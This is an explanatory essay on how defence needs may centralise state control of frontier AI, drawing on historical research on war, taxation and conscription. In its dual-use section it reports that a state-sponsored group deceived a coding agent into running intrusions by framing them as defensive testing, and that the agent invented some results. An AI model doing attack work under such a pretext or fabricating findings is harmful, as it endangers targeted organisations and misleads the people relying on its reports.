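# How national defence needs shape government control over frontier AI development

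## What is government control of frontier AI, and why would defence call for it?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence models at a given time, together with the companies that train them, known as frontier developers. Government control of frontier AI is a state's power to decide how a company develops or releases such a model, or how people use it. A state can hold this power without owning the company.

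Historians and political scientists have long argued that preparing for war makes states larger, richer and more centralised, with decisions moving from many private or local bodies to a few national authorities. Armed forces and intelligence agencies now want frontier models and want to keep them from rivals, so decisions about AI may also move to national authorities.

### Who builds frontier AI, and with what

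A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights. To train it, a developer runs huge quantities of text, code and images through specialised chips, which adjust the weights until the model gives useful answers. The finished weights are a computer file, so anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model.

According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), a small number of firms in the United States and China produce the leading models, and the two countries control about 90 per cent of the computing power behind them. The best-known American developers are OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini) and xAI (Grok). Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of staying at the leading edge multiplies by two to three and a half each year.

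Most of that money buys compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity that train and run models. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) lists the inputs as chips, electricity, water, data sets and a skilled workforce, and points out that a shortage of one leaves the others idle. For example, a country cannot use its chips if it cannot power or cool them. The workforce is small compared with any army, but expanding it is slow and expensive. Data centres are large and immobile, and Iran has already targeted some with drones.

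Private investors pay for nearly all frontier AI development. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure between January and June 2026, nearly four times the $2.33 billion it spent in the same months of 2025, according to the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. It has committed more than $500 billion to six partners over a decade, and two of its main suppliers, Amazon and Google, are also among its top shareholders, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*. Its Nasdaq listing on 19 November 2026 raised $81.3 billion, one of the largest sums from any listing, as the Romanian newspaper Adevărul reported in *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*.

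### Why one model serves civilians and soldiers alike

A technology is dual-use when it has both civilian and military purposes. A frontier model is almost inherently dual-use because its developer does not train it for one particular job. For example, a model that can find a flaw in a program helps the program's owner fix it and helps an intruder break in.

An espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 shows how similar cyber attack and defence can be. Woodward and Rogoyski report that a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's coding agent against roughly thirty organisations, and that the agent did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. The operators had tricked the model into treating the job as defensive security testing, which involves much the same steps as an attack. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded, and the model invented some results,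 so people had to check its findings.

Armed forces therefore buy much the same product as everyone else. The US Department of Defense ("the Pentagon", also styled the Department of War since September 2025) runs commercial frontier models on classified systems and on GenAI.mil, an unclassified portal for its staff, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). The civilian version can be the better tool. One anonymous official told Vincent that they could do in 20 minutes at home, with a private Claude subscription, what took four hours on government systems. This is one person's estimate, but it fits the official's complaint that the portal did not let them build agents or connect it to an inbox.

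*The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) argues that governments overrate the military importance of the largest models, because an adversary can get weaponisable capabilities from task-specific systems that use specialised data and widely available hardware. If this is right, controlling frontier AI would leave much of military AI unaffected.

### Four defence needs

The military's most basic need is to use frontier models. In July 2025 the Pentagon made deals with Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI for work on national security missions (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). Buying a model does not guarantee that it will do what the military asks, because developers train models to refuse some requests. Biddle (2026) found through a freedom-of-information lawsuit that the military wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates" (*The Pentagon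 Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*). The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, has also called the department's earlier reliance on a single model a mistake, since the leading model changes from month to month.

A state may also want to deny the model to rivals. It usually does this through export controls, which are legal limits on passing goods, software or technical knowledge to foreign countries or foreign nationals. The United States tightened its limits on advanced chips bound for China from October 2022. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration extended export controls to the weights of the largest closed models (those with private weights), setting the threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations in training. A state can't easily deny rivals a model once its developer publishes the weights, as several Chinese companies do. In July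 2026, British and American government testers had Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, attack a simulated corporate network. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The strongest closed models succeeded in six or seven, with their safeguards switched off for the test.

Theft also defeats denial and gives the thief a model without the cost of training it, so protection is a separate need. In January 2026 a court convicted a former Google engineer of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets to benefit China, according to Mint's *AI national security threat*. In October the police arrested an OpenAI engineer who, prosecutors allege, had hidden a recorder in an executive conference room. Jay Clayton, who chairs the White House's Super Intelligence Force, cited that arrest when he called state-sponsored espionage a reality, but he did not say that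 a state was behind the case, as Asianet Newsable noted in *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) concludes that the security of these companies is the state's responsibility and should not be a private business decision.

Defence would also want control to get early warning of dangerous skills, which can appear quickly in a model that nobody built as a weapon. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported in March 2026 that in eighteen months the best public models had gone from making almost no progress on a simulated attack on a company to completing more than half of it, at about £65 an attempt. Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview, which it previewed in April, has found thousands of software vulnerabilities (SiliconANGLE, 2026). On 2 June President Trump signed an executive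 order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that sets up a classified process for measuring such skills. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides which models have cyber capabilities advanced enough to make them "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model, down from 90 days in an earlier draft.

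These needs conflict in practice. A model is most useful to an army when thousands of people can use it from an ordinary desk, but every extra user or server gives spies another way in. Woodward and Rogoyski also expect repeated denial of access to drive foreign customers, including allies, to other suppliers.

### Control over use, access and development

A state can control the use of a model (what people do with it), access to it (who may have it), or its development (what a company trains, under what conditions, and whether it trains at all). It can hold one of these kinds of control without the others.

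A purchase contract governs how a model is used, and can bind the buyer as much as the seller. OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts rule out using its models for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons or to make high-stakes automated decisions, as Broadband Breakfast reported in *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Such terms do not give the Pentagon a say over what OpenAI trains next. Export controls govern who can access a model. Officials can block its transfer abroad without restricting its training or domestic use.

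American officials have been most reluctant to claim power over development. The June order expressly does not authorise mandatory licences for developing or releasing new models. The podcast host Rob Wiblin goes further in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. He thinks China may already be stealing model weights, and suggests that Congress could require companies to prevent such theft before they train more powerful models. Such a requirement would give the government power over development for the sake of security, but no new power over how anyone uses the models.

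### A scale of control

The instruments open to a government run from ordinary purchasing to ownership.

| Instrument | What the government can do | What it mainly controls |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase contract | Buy the model and bargain over terms | Its own use |
| Reporting | Learn about training runs, incidents or customers | Nothing directly; it supplies information for other powers |
| Testing before release | Examine a model before the public has it | Access, if a bad result can delay release |
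| Access limits | Decide which countries, companies or people may have the model | Access |
| Compelled priority | Put defence orders ahead of other customers' | Use, and development where compute is scarce |
| State ownership | Run the company or its assets | Use, access and development |

Neighbouring rows overlap. Google, Microsoft and other companies agreed in May 2026 to give the government access to their models, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*, and the system under the June order is also voluntary. But the order lets officials help choose the trusted partners who get a model early, which makes the testing scheme partly a limit on access. The law firm A&O Shearman notes in *Trump administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* that the order contains no criteria for this choice.

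A government can apply pressure even as a purchaser, because it can refuse to buy. In 2026, after a dispute over contract terms, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a US finding that excludes a supplier from some or all defence contracting on security grounds. The US government can also compel priority under the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 law that lets the president give defence orders priority and allocate materials. In principle, the president could use it to have military orders for chips filled before others.

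In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) calls for nationalisation, the transfer of a company or its assets to the state. He describes AI as a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not hold. Adam Thierer opposes this in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and regards such calls as a habit that returns with every major technological revolution. Some forecasters instead expect soft nationalisation, in which the government gradually gains powers over private developers without taking ownership.

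Governments can impose strict controls before milder ones. A June 2026 export-control directive took two leading American models offline worldwide for 18 days (Rasser, 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*), while testing before release remained voluntary.

### The claim under test

The argument that defence centralises control of AI starts with a perceived military threat, which creates a defence need. That need justifies giving the government a power over AI. The power then moves decisions to central government and stays in place after the threat has passed.

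*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) claims that governments have brought every dual-use technology that materially changes state power under their authority "in national security applications". That last phrase narrows the claim considerably, since a state can tap the telephone network for security purposes without controlling how telephones are designed. Similarly, the claim could be true of military uses of AI but not of its development. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, expect governments to become more involved in development itself as AI gains strategic importance. However, they cite economic as well as military importance, so growing involvement alone would not show that defence was the cause.

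The argument that foreign threats create a defence need for government control fails if control grows for reasons that have little to do with rivals' forces. Gupta and Reddie argue that without a settled definition of "AI weaponization", officials can renegotiate compute thresholds as domestic priorities shift, until security policy becomes a contest over industrial competitiveness. Woodward and Rogoyski say that developers under pressure to raise money have their own reasons to advertise how dangerous their models are. Evidence that controls follow trade interests or company publicity more closely than foreign capabilities would count against the argument.

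A defence need does not justify a new government power if the government can meet it by asking or paying companies. As long as the voluntary agreements of 2026 stay voluntary, they are therefore evidence against the next link in the argument, that defence needs justify new powers. The link is tested when a company refuses, and it fails if officials accept the refusal and manage without the company's help.

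Centralisation means that decisions move to a central authority from whoever made them before. New powers that stay scattered among agencies, or that leave the company's choices unchanged, would not amount to centralisation. Under the June order, the NSA's director, with other officials, decides whether a model counts as covered, but the developer still makes the more important decision of whether and when to release it.

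Nobody can yet observe whether government powers over AI outlast the threat, because governments still perceive one. The Trump administration rescinded the January 2025 controls on model weights in May 2025, before their main obligations took effect. But the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 stayed in force, and officials used it for the directive of June 2026. Repeal of a rule is therefore weak evidence that a power has ended; repeal of a statute or the closure of an office would be stronger. Powers can also weaken without repeal. Barnett (2026) warns in *The Closing Window* that the spread of hardware, better algorithms and the release of dangerous models could leave governments unable to restrain AI development even if they wanted to.

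### Why conscription and industrial mobilisation matter

Conscription is compulsory military service, usually used to raise a mass army, which draws on a large share of the adult population. In industrial mobilisation, the state redirects factories, materials and labour to military production. Both require state capacity, which is a government's ability to tax, administer and enforce its decisions. For example, officials need to know where millions of men live in order to draft them, and who has steel in order to ration it.

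War may have centralised states in the past because governments had to raise armies and run factories. If so, the analogy between frontier AI and the world wars is weak, because AI requires hardly any soldiers and investors have built it without state direction. But if military need alone was enough to centralise states, a classified test and a few officials with the power to license exports might centralise decisions about AI just as well.

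Private revenue also gives AI companies more bargaining power with government. Anthropic's Pentagon contract was worth up to $200 million, while the company took in $16.3 billion in the first six months of 2026. It could afford to lose the contract, although it estimates the wider business cost of its exclusion in the billions. But a government can direct a handful of companies and their data centres more easily than thousands of workshops. If the chips or electricity needed for compute ran short in a crisis, the armed forces would have to compete with commercial customers for them, and officials might then turn to priority orders and allocations, as in earlier mobilisations.

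## Does preparing for war centralise states?

The best-known version of the argument that war builds states comes from the American sociologist Charles Tilly, who wrote in 1975 that "war made the state, and the state made war". Centeno (1997), in *Blood and Debt*, considers this the best summary of the idea. Most of the evidence concerns taxation, because taxes show how much a government can take from its population and how much administration it has to collect it.

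### Tilly's account

*War Making and State Making as Organized Crime* (Tilly, 1985) starts with a ruler who has armed rivals abroad and at home. An early European king could not fight a war unless great lords brought their own troops, and those lords might later turn the troops on him. To beat foreign rivals, he needed men, weapons, food and money. He could get some of this by conquest or by selling what he owned, but in the long run he had to borrow from merchants and tax his subjects regularly.

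Regular taxation needs an organisation to collect the money, keep the accounts and deal with people who refuse to pay. Kings also had to overcome the lords who controlled the regions they wanted to tax. The Tudors broke up the private armies of English nobles, and in the 1620s Louis XIII of France began destroying the castles of rebel lords. Each success made the next tax easier to raise, and the tax paid for a stronger army. Tilly stresses that nobody planned the national state, which was a by-product of rulers' efforts to win wars.

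In 1522 the French king borrowed 200,000 francs from the merchants of Paris to fight the emperor Charles V. By 1715 war borrowing had raised France's national debt to about 3 billion francs, equal to eighteen years of royal revenue.

In the last step of the account, the organisation built for war stays in place. Tilly's general rule is that more costly activities leave more organisation behind, but the cost depends on what the economy can easily supply. Prussia had a small population and wanted an army to match those of its larger neighbours, so it built an immense bureaucracy. Holland's rich commercial economy allowed it to raise high taxes with a small bureaucracy. By the same rule, a government that can buy frontier models from companies that have already built them needs less new administration than one that must raise the money and build them itself.

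In his 1990 book *Coercion, Capital, and European States*, Tilly added that rulers bargained with merchants and bankers where cities were rich, and relied more on force where land was poor and towns were few. The states that combined money and force, such as France and Britain, eventually became the model for other states.

Tilly acknowledged that his 1985 essay offered "few illustrations and no evidence worthy of the name". He compared governments to protection rackets because they often exaggerate or even create the threats they offer protection from. Military preparation could therefore centralise a state even if the danger were not real.

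### Higgs and the ratchet

Tilly observes that taxes and debt rarely fell back after a war, a pattern economists call a ratchet effect. In Britain, taxes rose from 15 to 24 per cent of national income during the Napoleonic Wars.

In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economist Robert Higgs used the ratchet to explain the growth of American government in the twentieth century. He argued that government expands suddenly in a war or depression and shrinks afterwards, but remains larger than it would have been without the crisis. He did not claim that crises explain all growth, since government also grew in normal years.

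Higgs distinguished between a government spending more and gaining more authority. A government only spends more when it hires soldiers at market wages and buys steel at the market price, but it gains power over other people's decisions when it drafts the soldiers and decides who may have the steel. Higgs thought that governments give such orders partly because this hides costs that would be visible in a tax bill. By his distinction, a large Pentagon budget for frontier AI models is not in itself evidence of centralisation.

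Higgs gave two reasons why government does not shrink all the way back after a war. First, new agencies acquire staff and clients who defend them, and courts and legislatures leave precedents behind. Second, people get used to the controls, and when the disasters that critics predicted do not happen, the next extension of power seems less alarming. Econlib's *Government Growth* cites New York City's rent controls, which date from the Second World War, as an example. It also says that governments reversed much of their wartime expansion once the wars ended, so the ratchet refers only to the expansion that remained.

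The economist Tyler Cowen, quoted by Econlib, doubts that war was necessary for most of this growth. Sweden stayed out of both world wars and had a fairly mild depression in the 1930s, yet its government is among the largest in the developed world relative to its economy. Many Western governments were also growing before 1914. Sweden did rearm during the Second World War, so it is not a clear example of a country that didn't prepare for war. But Cowen's objection is still a strong one against crediting defence with all the growth of the modern state, because most of that growth is now welfare spending.

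### When money decides wars

Europeans fought constantly in the Middle Ages without building modern states, so war alone cannot explain why such states later arose. *State Capacity and Military Conflict* (Gennaioli and Voth, 2015) argues that war builds states when money decides who wins. It argues that money became decisive because of the "military revolution", a series of innovations that made war far more expensive. Cannon could destroy medieval walls, so rulers built costly new fortresses, and they began to keep and train professional armies all year round.

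A toy contest illustrates the idea. It is much simpler than their model. Two states fight, with revenues R1 and R2, and the first state's chance of winning is:

λ·R1/(R1+R2) + (1−λ)/2

The number λ (lambda) runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much revenue determines who wins the war. At λ = 0 each state has a 50% chance of winning, and at λ = 1 its chance equals its share of their combined revenue. Suppose the second state's revenue, R2, is 40 and the first state raises its revenue from 60 to 80.

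| λ | Chance of winning with 60 | Chance of winning with 80 | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 55% | 58.3% | 3.3 |
| 1 | 60% | 66.7% | 6.7 |

If money does not affect who wins a war, raising extra revenue is a poor investment and can even leave a state worse off. Suppose the winner takes the revenue of both states. At λ = 0, the first state can expect to end up with 50 if it raises 60, and with 60 if it raises 80. It can expect to keep only half of the extra 20, because it may lose the war and everything it has collected. At λ = 1, it can expect to end up with 60 if it raises 60 and 80 if it raises 80, as it would in peace. Even then, the threat of war gives it no additional reason to collect taxes, and it still has to pay for the fighting.

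For war to build states, extra money must therefore have a stronger effect than in the toy contest. Gennaioli and Voth allow for this by raising each side's revenue to a power m (which they call λ, though it differs from the λ above). If the armies are the same size, m = 1 gives the bottom row of the table. At m = 3, the same increase in revenue raises the chance of winning from about 77 to 89 per cent.

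In their model, each ruler decides how much of the country to bring under central taxation before knowing whether war will come. Local power holders lose income when he does this, so he must fight them or buy them off. If the two countries are identical, each ruler chooses a revenue of:

(1/c)·[1 + (θ/4)·(m − 3)]

Here c is the cost of overcoming local opposition and θ (theta) is the probability of war. Without a threat of war, θ is 0 and revenue is 1/c. If war is certain and m is 1, revenue is half as large, because the war consumes half of what the ruler would otherwise enjoy. The threat of war increases revenue only if m is above 3, where the model is not guaranteed to have a stable solution.

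In a simplified version of the model, the effect of the threat of war depends on how divided each country is. When money matters little to winning, the threat discourages all rulers from centralising. As money matters more, rulers of cohesive countries start to centralise, while rulers of divided countries hold back because they expect to lose anyway. Both centralise only when money matters a great deal.

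### The evidence from 374 battles

Gennaioli and Voth tested this using the results of 374 European battles between 1500 and 1800 and the tax revenues and populations of the states that fought them. Before 1650, the richer side won less than half the time. After 1650, it won more often than it lost, and the greater its revenue advantage, the better its chances. Over the whole period, a one-standard-deviation increase in the revenue gap was associated with the richer side's chance of winning rising from 54.5 to 62.8 per cent. A larger population made no consistent difference.

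They then asked whether states collected more tax when money mattered more in battle. They measured annual tax revenue per person in days of an urban worker's wages. In England it rose from 1.5 days in 1500 to 15.5 in the 1780s, while in the Ottoman Empire it fell slightly. On average, a one-standard-deviation increase in the military value of money was associated with an extra 2.4 days of revenue, compared with a mean of 7.4. The relationship was about two and a half times as strong in cohesive countries as in divided ones. They judged cohesion by a country's size, ethnic mix and number of predecessor states in 1300.

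Divided countries sometimes gave up, as the model predicts. After 1650, their tax burden fell in a third of the fifty-year periods in the data, compared with an eighth for cohesive countries. Before 1650, countries whose neighbours often fought wars increased their taxes more slowly than average whether or not they were divided, but after 1650 only divided countries did, which also fits the model.

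The evidence is thinner than the number of battles suggests. The estimate for the years before 1650 uses only 38 battles, and the one for later years is significant only at the 10 per cent level. The main tax results use 53 observations. Gennaioli and Voth say they are checking whether the correlations fit their theory, and don't claim to have measured a causal effect. They try to separate the threat of war from a ruler's choice to fight by looking at wars among neighbouring states, but in one of their two tests, those wars only weakly predict a country's own wars.

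The study does show that the link between war and taxation appeared while states still fought mainly with paid professionals, before the mass armies that followed the French Revolution. This finding is therefore more relevant to frontier AI than a theory based on drafting soldiers would be. It also raises the question of what happens when rulers can get money from outside their own countries, a possibility the model excludes.

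### Latin America and the use of other people's money

Rulers who can find money outside domestic taxes may fight wars without building much of a state. Centeno argues this about Latin America after independence, using data from eleven countries. For most of the nineteenth century, at least a third of the countries were at war, counting civil wars, and their governments spent most of their budgets on the military and on debts from earlier wars. Yet Brazil and Chile, for which the records are best, never raised half as much revenue per person as Britain. They got at least two-thirds of their revenue from customs duties, compared with about a third in Britain. A government can collect customs at a few ports, without officials in every district.

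Centeno concludes that war builds states only under three conditions. The government must be unable to pay for war from outside sources, such as the American silver and foreign loans that spared the Spanish monarchy from taxing its provinces more heavily. It must already have some administration, because war brings chaos and defeat to a state without one. It must also control its territory and have the support of a powerful social class, since otherwise collecting taxes costs more than it is worth.

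The scale of the wars matters too. According to a 2016 review, Centeno's 2002 book *Blood and Debt* contrasts Europe's total wars with Latin America's limited wars, which left debts but did not improve the ability to tax. In *The Peaceful Century*, Centeno describes how weak institutions and the rarity of international war reinforced each other.

*Beyond Colonialism* (Schenoni 2025) disputes the claim that these governments could rely on foreign money. Half of the states that fought in the nineteenth century were in default on their debts or under naval blockade at the time. It finds that during international disputes in which states threatened or used force, tariffs and foreign loans did not rise, and in some cases fell, while currencies lost about 20 per cent of their value. Inflation of this kind works as a tax on the population. Broadstreet's *How War Made the State*, which describes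 the same research for the years up to 1913, reports that coups and civil wars were about twice as likely during international wars. This suggests that governments were taking more from their people and meeting resistance, as in Tilly's account.

Schenoni argues that what happened next depended on who won, because victory gave the wartime government and its policies lasting authority, while defeat discredited them. State capacity therefore grew in Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica and Uruguay, and declined in Bolivia, Nicaragua, Paraguay and Peru. Losing a war reduced railway building and revenue per person for more than twenty years. By comparing Paraguay with a weighted mix of other countries, he estimated that without its defeat it would have had over 250 more miles of railway after two decades, and three times the revenue.

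Centeno's account is closer to Schenoni's than it looks, because Centeno also reports that government grew in Argentina and Brazil after they won wars in the 1860s and 1870s, and that defeat almost eliminated the state in Paraguay and Peru. Schenoni's case studies cover only severe wars, which caused at least 5,000 casualties, lasted two years or more and destroyed half the loser's forces. His findings therefore provide little evidence about the smaller conflicts on which Centeno's argument partly rests. Catastrophic defeat also kills people and destroys property, so discredited policies may not explain all of Paraguay's decline.

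If Schenoni is right, preparing for war is enough to make a government look for resources, since the disputes he studies include threats that never led to war. But the lasting gains in his study follow victories. A long rivalry that never ends in war, such as the one between the United States and China over AI, produces no victory or defeat to vindicate or discredit the policies that governments adopted because of it.

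### Africa and the price of territory

Jeffrey Herbst's *States and Power in Africa* (2000) explains why rivalry produced less centralisation in Africa. *Military Rivalries, Alliances and Taxation* summarises Herbst's condition for centralisation as a population dense enough to make losing territory worse than fighting for it. In much of Africa, land was plentiful and people were few, so rulers had little reason to pay for soldiers and tax collectors in distant, thinly populated districts.

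After independence, foreign governments generally accepted the old colonial borders, so weak states could survive without defending all their territory. Tilly's 1985 essay makes a similar point about new states in general. Foreign patrons often armed and trained these states' armies, so rulers did not have to bargain with taxpayers. These states ended up with strong armies and weak civilian institutions, unlike those in Europe.

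Defenders of Tilly can reply that Herbst describes places where the cause was missing, so we should expect the effect to be missing too. This is fair, but if scholars add a new condition after every counter-example, the theory can never fail. The conditions are useful only if scholars can check them before knowing whether the state became more centralised.

### The Cold War United States

The United States after 1945 is a harder case for the theory. It faced a powerful rival for four decades, its weapons were extremely expensive and its government was already good at collecting taxes. In 1941 the political scientist Harold Lasswell had warned of a "garrison state", in which specialists in violence would dominate society. Aaron Friedberg's *In the Shadow of the Garrison State* (2000) asks why the country did not become one.

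Friedberg argues that Americans distrusted central power and that their political institutions gave opponents of a larger state many chances to block it. Businesses and taxpayers also had interests to defend. These pressures limited taxes and economic planning, and helped defeat proposals for universal military training. They also shifted weapons production from government arsenals and shipyards towards private contractors. Friedberg thinks this restraint helped the United States in the long run because it protected the economy that paid for the military effort.

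Friedberg's case shows that a long military rivalry need not lead to state ownership or a planned economy, but the rivalry still changed the state. The National Security Act of 1947 created the Central Intelligence Agency and put the armed services under a single secretary of defence. Military spending never returned to its 1930s level. The Pentagon also decided which weapons it wanted, and a contractor with no other large customer had little choice but to develop them. The government thus gained a great deal of control over weapons development, even though private companies kept the factories.

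Friedberg's account supports the idea that domestic opposition changes the form of centralisation as well as its extent. Frontier developers are in a stronger position than most Cold War arms makers because most of their money comes from private customers and investors. But they hold secrets that the state may want to keep from rivals, and buying from a company does not by itself secure those secrets.

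### Conditions for any technology

The same questions apply to cannon, aircraft or AI models. They concern a resource that armed forces need, whether that is money, uranium, factory space or compute.

1. Does having more of the resource clearly improve the chance of winning? If rivals can do almost as well with much less, a government has little reason to gather more of it. Gennaioli and Voth's results suggest that a small advantage is not enough.

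2. Does the government need new authority to get the resource? A state that can borrow, import or buy what it needs at an acceptable price may arm itself without taking decisions away from anyone. Shortages, secrecy and refusals to sell make new powers more likely.

3. Does the government have people who can manage the resource? Centeno's cases suggest that a state without capable officials will struggle to use new powers, however great the threat. For a technical resource, this means officials who understand it well enough to give sensible orders.

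4. How easily can the owners of the resource resist? Local lords, wealthy families and private companies have all forced governments to bargain. If they are strong, centralisation is more likely to take the form of contracts and shared control than of direct command.

5. Would losing cost more than preparing? Governments put up with the expense and opposition that centralisation brings when they fear for something valuable, such as populated territory or their own survival. A limited conflict, or a foreign guarantee of safety, weakens this motive.

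6. What would keep the new powers in place after the danger has passed? Permanent agencies, statutes, court rulings and groups that benefit from the controls all make a return to the old arrangement less likely. A power that depends on a temporary order or a single contract is easier to give up, unless officials can renew it whenever they wish.

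## Does the process depend on conscription?

States at war seem to centralise even without conscription, although in the two world wars governments drafted millions of people and took on many new powers in the same years. Gennaioli and Voth find that European taxes rose as money became more important in war, at a time when rulers still hired most of their soldiers.

Conscription did have two effects of its own. It extended the state's reach, because officials had to find young men, examine them and punish those who stayed away. It also gave the population something to bargain with. A government that needs millions of people to risk their lives has a reason to offer them votes, pensions or heavier taxes on the rich. A technology that needs few people could let a state extend its reach without offering much in return.

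### Registers, doctors and police

Britain registered people aged between 15 and 65 in 1915 and began drafting men the following year. In September 1939 it registered the whole civilian population and issued identity cards, which officials used for conscription and food rationing. The cards remained in use after the war, and in December 1950 a motorist named Clarence Willcock refused to show his to a policeman. A court convicted him. The Lord Chief Justice upheld the conviction but criticised the police for routinely demanding cards under a wartime law. The government abolished the cards in 1952 but kept the register, which the new National Health Service was using to track patients.

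The United States had a much smaller central government when it entered the First World War, yet local draft boards registered about 24 million men in 1917 and 1918. Doctors examined the men the boards called up, so the government also gained medical records on a large part of a generation.

Governments have other reasons to keep such records, including taxation and schooling. HistoryNet describes how European states in the early nineteenth century came to run schools, railways and postal services and took responsibility for policing, a much broader change than conscription. The United States ended its draft in 1973, but the government can now learn far more about residents from tax and social security records than draft boards could in 1917.

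To control frontier AI, officials need to know about a few companies, their data centres and their largest training runs. They need engineers and inspectors to gather this information, and a conscription register would not help.

### How railways made mass armies possible

Conscription is much older than the mass army. Sweden was drafting men by 1617 and France by 1636, but people with property could usually claim an exemption or pay a substitute. Armies also stayed fairly small because they had to carry their supplies by wagon or take food from the land they crossed. An army of millions would soon have starved. Railways removed this limit, and the telegraph let generals command forces spread over long distances.

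Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2014), in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, tested this explanation on thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000. The averages below come from the working paper version of the article and cover only years when these countries were at war.

| Century | Average size of army | Share of population |
|---|---|---|
| 17th | 95,000 | 1.8% |
| 18th | 180,000 | 1.6% |
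| 19th | 482,000 | 1.7% |
| 20th | 2,763,000 | 3.4% |

Railways first played a major part in a war in 1859, when France fought in Italy. Onorato and colleagues compared each country with itself over time and found that armies were about 2 million men larger after 1859. Armies shrank by about 1.2 million after 1970, when effective cruise missiles became available. There was no similar jump after the French Revolution of 1789, which many scholars credit with creating the mass army. France had 732,000 soldiers in 1794, or 2.7 per cent of its population, while in the world wars it mobilised more than 15 per cent.

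Each additional 1,000 kilometres of railway was associated with about 44,000 more troops. Onorato and colleagues consider the possibility that states wanting large armies built more railways, which would make this figure misleading. They cite research by the economist Dan Bogart, who found that governments expecting war tended to nationalise railways but did not build more track. They also compare the British army, which could use trains, with the navy, which could not. Between 1813 and 1917, the navy grew by a little over 150 per cent and the army by 1,231 per cent.

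Countries with longer railways were more likely to have universal conscription, which allowed no exemptions for property and no paid substitutes, but they were no more likely to have conscription in general. Except in Prussia in 1813, lasting universal systems arrived in Europe in the late nineteenth century or later. Onorato and colleagues suggest that railways made very large armies useful, and that governments then drafted all classes to fill them.

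Governments drafted mass armies because hiring volunteers would have cost too much. Suppose each man would need £100 a year to join freely, and the army pays a conscript £30. The draft then takes £70 a year from him, as a tax would, although the £70 appears in no budget. For 3 million men, this hidden tax is £210 million a year. An AI programme that employs a few thousand people can pay them the full market wage, so the government has much less reason to compel them to work.

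The evidence that precision weapons ended the mass army is weaker. The link between cruise missiles and smaller armies disappears when both world wars are left out, and missiles had no statistically significant effect on whether a country drafted its soldiers. Great powers have also fought few wars since 1970. The United States ended its draft near the end of the unpopular Vietnam War, so politics may explain its decision at least as well as technology.

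Bogart's research also describes a precedent for AI. Private companies built most railways, and governments that felt threatened tended to take them over. In the countries he studied, the privately owned share of track fell from 93 per cent in 1860 to 74 per cent in 1900. But those railways carried mass armies, so we can't tell from his figures whether governments would have wanted them as much if their armies had been smaller.

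### Taxes on the rich

Canada fought the first years of the First World War with volunteers and paid for it with tariffs, consumption taxes and debt. As late as April 1917, its finance minister rejected an income tax. The government announced conscription in May. Trade unions and the left demanded a "conscription of wealth" too, and in July the government introduced an income tax bill.

Scheve and Stasavage (2015) use this case in *Taxing the Rich* to illustrate what they call a compensatory argument. They argue that people support much heavier taxes on the rich when they think the state has favoured the rich in some other way, such as through a draft that takes poor men's lives and leaves large fortunes alone.

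Scheve and Stasavage collected the top rate of income tax in twenty countries from 1800 to 2013. After a war of mass mobilisation, the top rate was 15 to 17 percentage points higher than otherwise expected, depending on the method. Giving all men the vote had no such effect. They found the same contrast for inheritance taxes in *Democracy, War, and Wealth*. Their earlier article, *The Conscription of Wealth* (2010), proposed mass warfare as an alternative to the usual explanation, the influence of elections and workers' parties.

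Taxes rose for everyone in these wars, but most for the rich. The table shows the percentage of income that a British taxpayer paid in all taxes.

| Annual income | 1913 | 1918 | 1937 | 1941 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £100 | 5.4 | 9.9 | 10.4 | 19.1 |
| £1,000 | 5.2 | 16.9 | 11.8 | 32.2 |
| £10,000 | 8.0 | 42.5 | 39.1 | 68.3 |
| £50,000 | 8.4 | 50.6 | 56.7 | 90.7 |

*Higher taxes for the rich driven by mass mobilizations, changing beliefs*, a Stanford News interview, argues that governments did not tax the rich simply because they were desperate for money, since the most desperate countries were not the ones that taxed the rich most. Democracies also raised these taxes more than other countries did. In one version of the analysis, mass mobilisation added about 24 percentage points to the top rate in countries with competitive elections and about 1 point elsewhere. In another version, the gap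 was much smaller and could have been due to chance.

Other researchers think the bargain held only under certain conditions. Dorr and Shin (2020), in *War, inequality, and taxation*, studied up to 18 countries and concluded that mass warfare raised taxes on the rich only where elites lacked the economic resources to prevent it. *The unequal rise of progressive taxation revisited* reports much smaller tax increases in countries where war had destroyed much of the capital, because governments there wanted investors to rebuild. This is hard to reconcile with Scheve and Stasavage's claim that Britain and the United States, which suffered limited destruction, responded no more strongly than France.

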